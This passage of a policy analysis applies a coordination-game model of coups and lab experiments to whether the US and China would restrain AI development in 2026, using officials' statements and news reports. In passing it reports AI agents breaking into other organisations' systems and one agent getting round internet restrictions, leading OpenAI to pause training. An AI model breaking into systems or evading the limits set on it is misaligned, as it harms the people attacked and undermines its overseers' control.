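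The estimates do not show that plotters play a global game. Baker and colleagues assumed that the model has a single outcome and then asked which values fit best. The estimation would not work without a single outcome, so they also assumed that the error was below 2.51. An estimate below that limit is therefore weak evidence that coups have one predictable outcome. The estimated error also depends on how they defined weak and strong coups, and stricter definitions generally gave larger errors.

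Another simulation estimated what would have happened if people had had more reliable information. The number of coups in the model cannot change in this case, and the number that succeeded hardly did. Mainly, fewer popular coups failed, with the number falling from 3 to about 1 in the smaller sample used for this exercise. This fits the model's prediction that better private evidence mostly prevents mismatched choices, but the result relies on the model's own assumptions and on only three coups.

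### From students to governments

The students in the main experiment earned between about 14 and 22 euros, and those in New York about 30 dollars. These sums are small, but the students clearly responded to the payoffs, and people who take a game lightly can still show whether a mechanism works at all. The larger difference from governments is that the students had a safe option. In Heinemann and colleagues' game and in Szkup and Trevino's, a cautious player earned the same amount whatever the others did. A government that races has no such guarantee, because its rival's choice affects how much danger it faces. None of these experiments included a catastrophe that could strike both players because of what either one did. People who fear such a loss may be more or less willing to take a chance on each other.

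The laboratory also made the problem easier. The experimenters told students what every outcome paid and how large the errors in their signals could be, and everyone had the same stakes. Rival governments would disagree about all of this, and the calculations for two sides that distrust each other's science suggest that such disagreement can move the threshold a long way. Where students failed to follow the model even under these easier conditions, I see little reason to expect governments to follow it more closely. The model's successes are weaker evidence about governments, which might depart from it for reasons that the experiments removed.

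Finally, the students had many rounds to learn from, while governments may decide whether to enter a pact only a few times. The students' choices before any feedback are therefore the closest match to governments' choices, and they fit the theory worst. Leaders have advisers and months to think, which could make up for some of the missing practice. But the students in Cabrales and colleagues' experiment learned to expect the worst of each other by being let down repeatedly, and advice can't give a government that experience before its first attempt at a pact.

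## Applying the model to the United States and China in 2026

The students in the experiments were told the payoff for every outcome and how accurate each other's hints were. Nobody gives the US and Chinese governments this information, so the model's inputs have to come from what officials on both sides had said and done by early December 2026. Their statements show a lot about what each government wants but very little about how dangerous it thinks AI is.

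### Who has seen what

Each government can learn about the danger privately from its own developers, testers and spies. How much either has learned this way is secret, but the information from developers is probably patchy. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents before the two could warn each other of them. Without such a system, a government may know less about its country's most advanced systems than the companies that built them.

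Washington probably has better private evidence, because dangerous behaviour tends to appear first in the most capable systems. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in the same report, judged that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the model, this inequality in evidence does not move the threshold as long as both sides know about it.

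Some evidence reaches both governments. Both can read the safety evaluations that developers and testing institutes publish, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international group of scientists. Both also saw that year's security incidents, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. VOA reported that Australia traced a breach of a government health data portal to one such agent.

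These are public signals in the model's sense, but nobody has turned them into a danger level that both governments accept. An official who thinks companies easily contained the incidents could infer a danger level of 20, while one who thinks the world was lucky could infer 60. Vague public evidence can still matter a lot if the private evidence is vague too. In the running example, if the public and private errors are both 10, restraint and racing are both possible when the public evidence points to a danger level of about 40.

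The two presidents' public assessments of AI's danger are no more exact, and neither has said how likely he thinks people are to lose control of it. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.) Back in Washington, he told reporters that it "may be too super", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Xi told him in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

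### What the two governments say is at stake

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, said in September 2026 that the United States cannot pause because China will not. Taken literally, this means he is certain that China will race. In the running example, a government with that certainty restrains only above a danger level of 60, while one that is unsure of its rival restrains above 40.

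Bessent's remark leaves out what the United States would do if China stopped, and the answer determines whether the two countries are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma.

American remarks in November point towards a prisoner's dilemma. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quoted Bessent as saying "We must stay ahead" and arguing that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep working at the frontier. Trump said the same day that "whoever wins SI wins". If leaders believe this, both G and L are very large. Multiplying both by ten in the running example makes joint restraint stable only above 200, which corresponds to a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe if each side would lose 400. The threshold would be 400, which corresponds to certain catastrophe.

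But Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. That worry is partly about G and partly about the benefits of racing together, which are not in the basic payoff table. If those benefits were worth 5 to each side, the threshold would rise from 40 to 45.

Chinese officials put more weight on joint responsibility. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that both countries have the capability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well together, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In September, a ministry spokesman said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI while upholding the United Nations as the main channel for global rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to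 maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). These statements are friendlier than the American ones but no better as evidence of the payoffs, because they don't show what China thinks it would lose by falling behind or whether it would stop if the United States did.

Asia Times (2026) reported that when news of the planned talks emerged in July, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race. They also expected further American controls, which they thought would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. This illustrates the problem with warnings between rivals, since an American warning about AI danger would do little to persuade people in Beijing if they took it for a sign of weakness.

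Each government may also think the other's projects are more dangerous than its own. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, although agents built with OpenAI's models carried out the year's best-known break-in. If both governments thought the rival's projects three times as dangerous as their own, the threshold would double, from 40 to 80. If only the United States thought so and China knew it, the threshold would be about 53.

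A government's actions are better evidence than its speeches, and the United States' actions were plainly competitive. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

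Such a rule could make restraint more likely. If it slowed China down, the United States would lose less by pausing and China would lose more. Moving 10 points of L from the American side to the Chinese side, so that L is 20 for the United States and 40 for China, lowers the shared threshold from 40 to 35. The threshold falls because the United States would then stop alone at 40, and China could rely on that. In practice, China could rely on it only if American leaders were prepared to use a safer lead to slow down, but they present the controls as a way to stay ahead.

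### Would either government stop alone?

No public statement from either government suggests that it would restrain AI development alone. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" AI, and in Washington he pressed for more data centres. VOA reported that one member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, but she belongs to the opposition party. China's calls for human control all concern joint action.

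OpenAI twice paused training in 2026 on its own evidence, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. It halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents' break-in, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After another agent got round internet restrictions in September, the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, which Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

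In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy on when to halt development, dropping its earlier pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely matches Fudenberg and Koh's result that only a firm that is strictly ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down.

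Neither example is a good guide to how governments would act. When OpenAI pauses, other American companies carry on, so the United States loses little of its lead and the pause doesn't show what a country would give up. Pausing for a few weeks also means giving up less than pausing until a rival agrees to join. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers faces lawsuits and angry customers if it continues, so it has reasons to stop that have little to do with a shared catastrophe.

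A company that falls behind can also count on courts and police to protect it from the winner, while a government has nobody to appeal to, so a government's L is larger. On the other hand, a government should care about harm to its whole population, while a company may count only its own losses. The pauses do show that decision-makers can act on alarming evidence while their rivals continue, but whether a government would do so when its security was at stake is still a guess.

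### The channels opened since September

The two governments held a dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, which was the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit that month, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their texts are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised it "in November 2026" in *China and the United States Reach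 Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

It is unclear whether the promised exchange happened. The two sides had agreed to hold it on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, but by 3 December neither government appeared to have announced, at least in English, that it had taken place.

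The presidents themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this and that neither government has explained how it would check compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" without giving details. In September he had publicly rejected guardrails while officials discussed them in private, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. He changed his position amid a series of technology outages in the United States, which may have helped to change his mind.

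Keeping humans in charge of weapons does not restrain AI development. It could still help indirectly if it made a country left behind less likely to be disarmed by a machine-speed attack, since fear of such an attack is part of L. But a promise that nobody can check will reduce that fear only slightly.

The incident channel is closer to what the model requires, because it could turn one side's private knowledge into something both know. Its scope is still undecided. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The other government would often learn of such an event anyway. A laboratory's finding, before any harm has occurred, that a new system evades its controls would be much more useful to that government, but much harder to share because it would also reveal what the system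 can do.

Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This exchange may matter more than the channel. If each government knew how the other's scientists measured danger, it would have less reason to suspect them of complacency, which would lower the threshold even if neither side shared any test results.

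The dialogue's place inside the trade talks is a weakness because it meets when trade negotiators meet, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Governments that expect the talks to lapse have little to gain from protecting them. The two militaries, by comparison, held a crisis-communication meeting in Washington and a maritime safety meeting in Shanghai in November alone, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Yet they were making slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, a simpler subject than AI.

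### Three sets of assumptions

Because the evidence is so thin, the model is most useful for comparing the consequences of different assumptions. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for either country. G is 10 and L is 30 throughout.

In the first case, the two governments play a coordination game and rely mostly on private evidence, with an error of 5. The second case adds strong public evidence, with an error of 3, that happens to be close to the truth. In the third, the evidence is private and accurate, but one government racing alone creates the full danger, so no level of danger would make a government restrain itself while the other races. "Either" means that both may restrain or both may race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

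| Assumptions | Danger level 10 | Danger level 30 | Danger level 50 | Danger level 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly private evidence | Both race | Both race | Both restrain | Both restrain |
| Strong public evidence | Both race | Either | Either | Both restrain |
| Neither stops alone | Both race | Both race | Either | Either |

The "mostly private" predictions near the threshold, at 30 and at 50, each have about a 96 per cent chance of being right.

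Where the table lists "either", current expectations favour racing, because each government can see the other building and Bessent has said that China will not stop. With strong public evidence, each would keep expecting the other to race until the evidence put the danger at about 55, and then both would stop. If neither would stop alone, those expectations could persist however much evidence there was, and a joint pact would have to change both sides' expectations at once.

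The third case fits the record best. American officials describe continued racing as the best protection against a rival's AI, and nobody in either government has described a danger that would justify stopping unilaterally. The first case is hard to reconcile with how closely the two governments watch each other. The second case requires more precise public evidence than the incidents and scientific reports have provided so far.

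The fit is weak evidence, however, because all three cases predict a race when the danger is low. If the four danger levels in the table are equally likely, and "either" means an even chance of racing, both governments would race about 49 per cent of the time in the first case, 50 per cent in the second and 75 per cent in the third. Someone who first thought the three cases equally likely should, after observing a race, raise the probability of the third only from 33 to 43 per cent. Officials' statements add some evidence, but Bessent and Trump were also speaking to voters and investors, who like to hear that the United States will win.

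The same test favours a prisoner's dilemma even more. If the prize were so large that racing was the dominant choice at all four danger levels, the model would always predict a race. Trump's interest in joint guardrails is consistent with this, because governments in a prisoner's dilemma also want an agreement if someone can enforce it.
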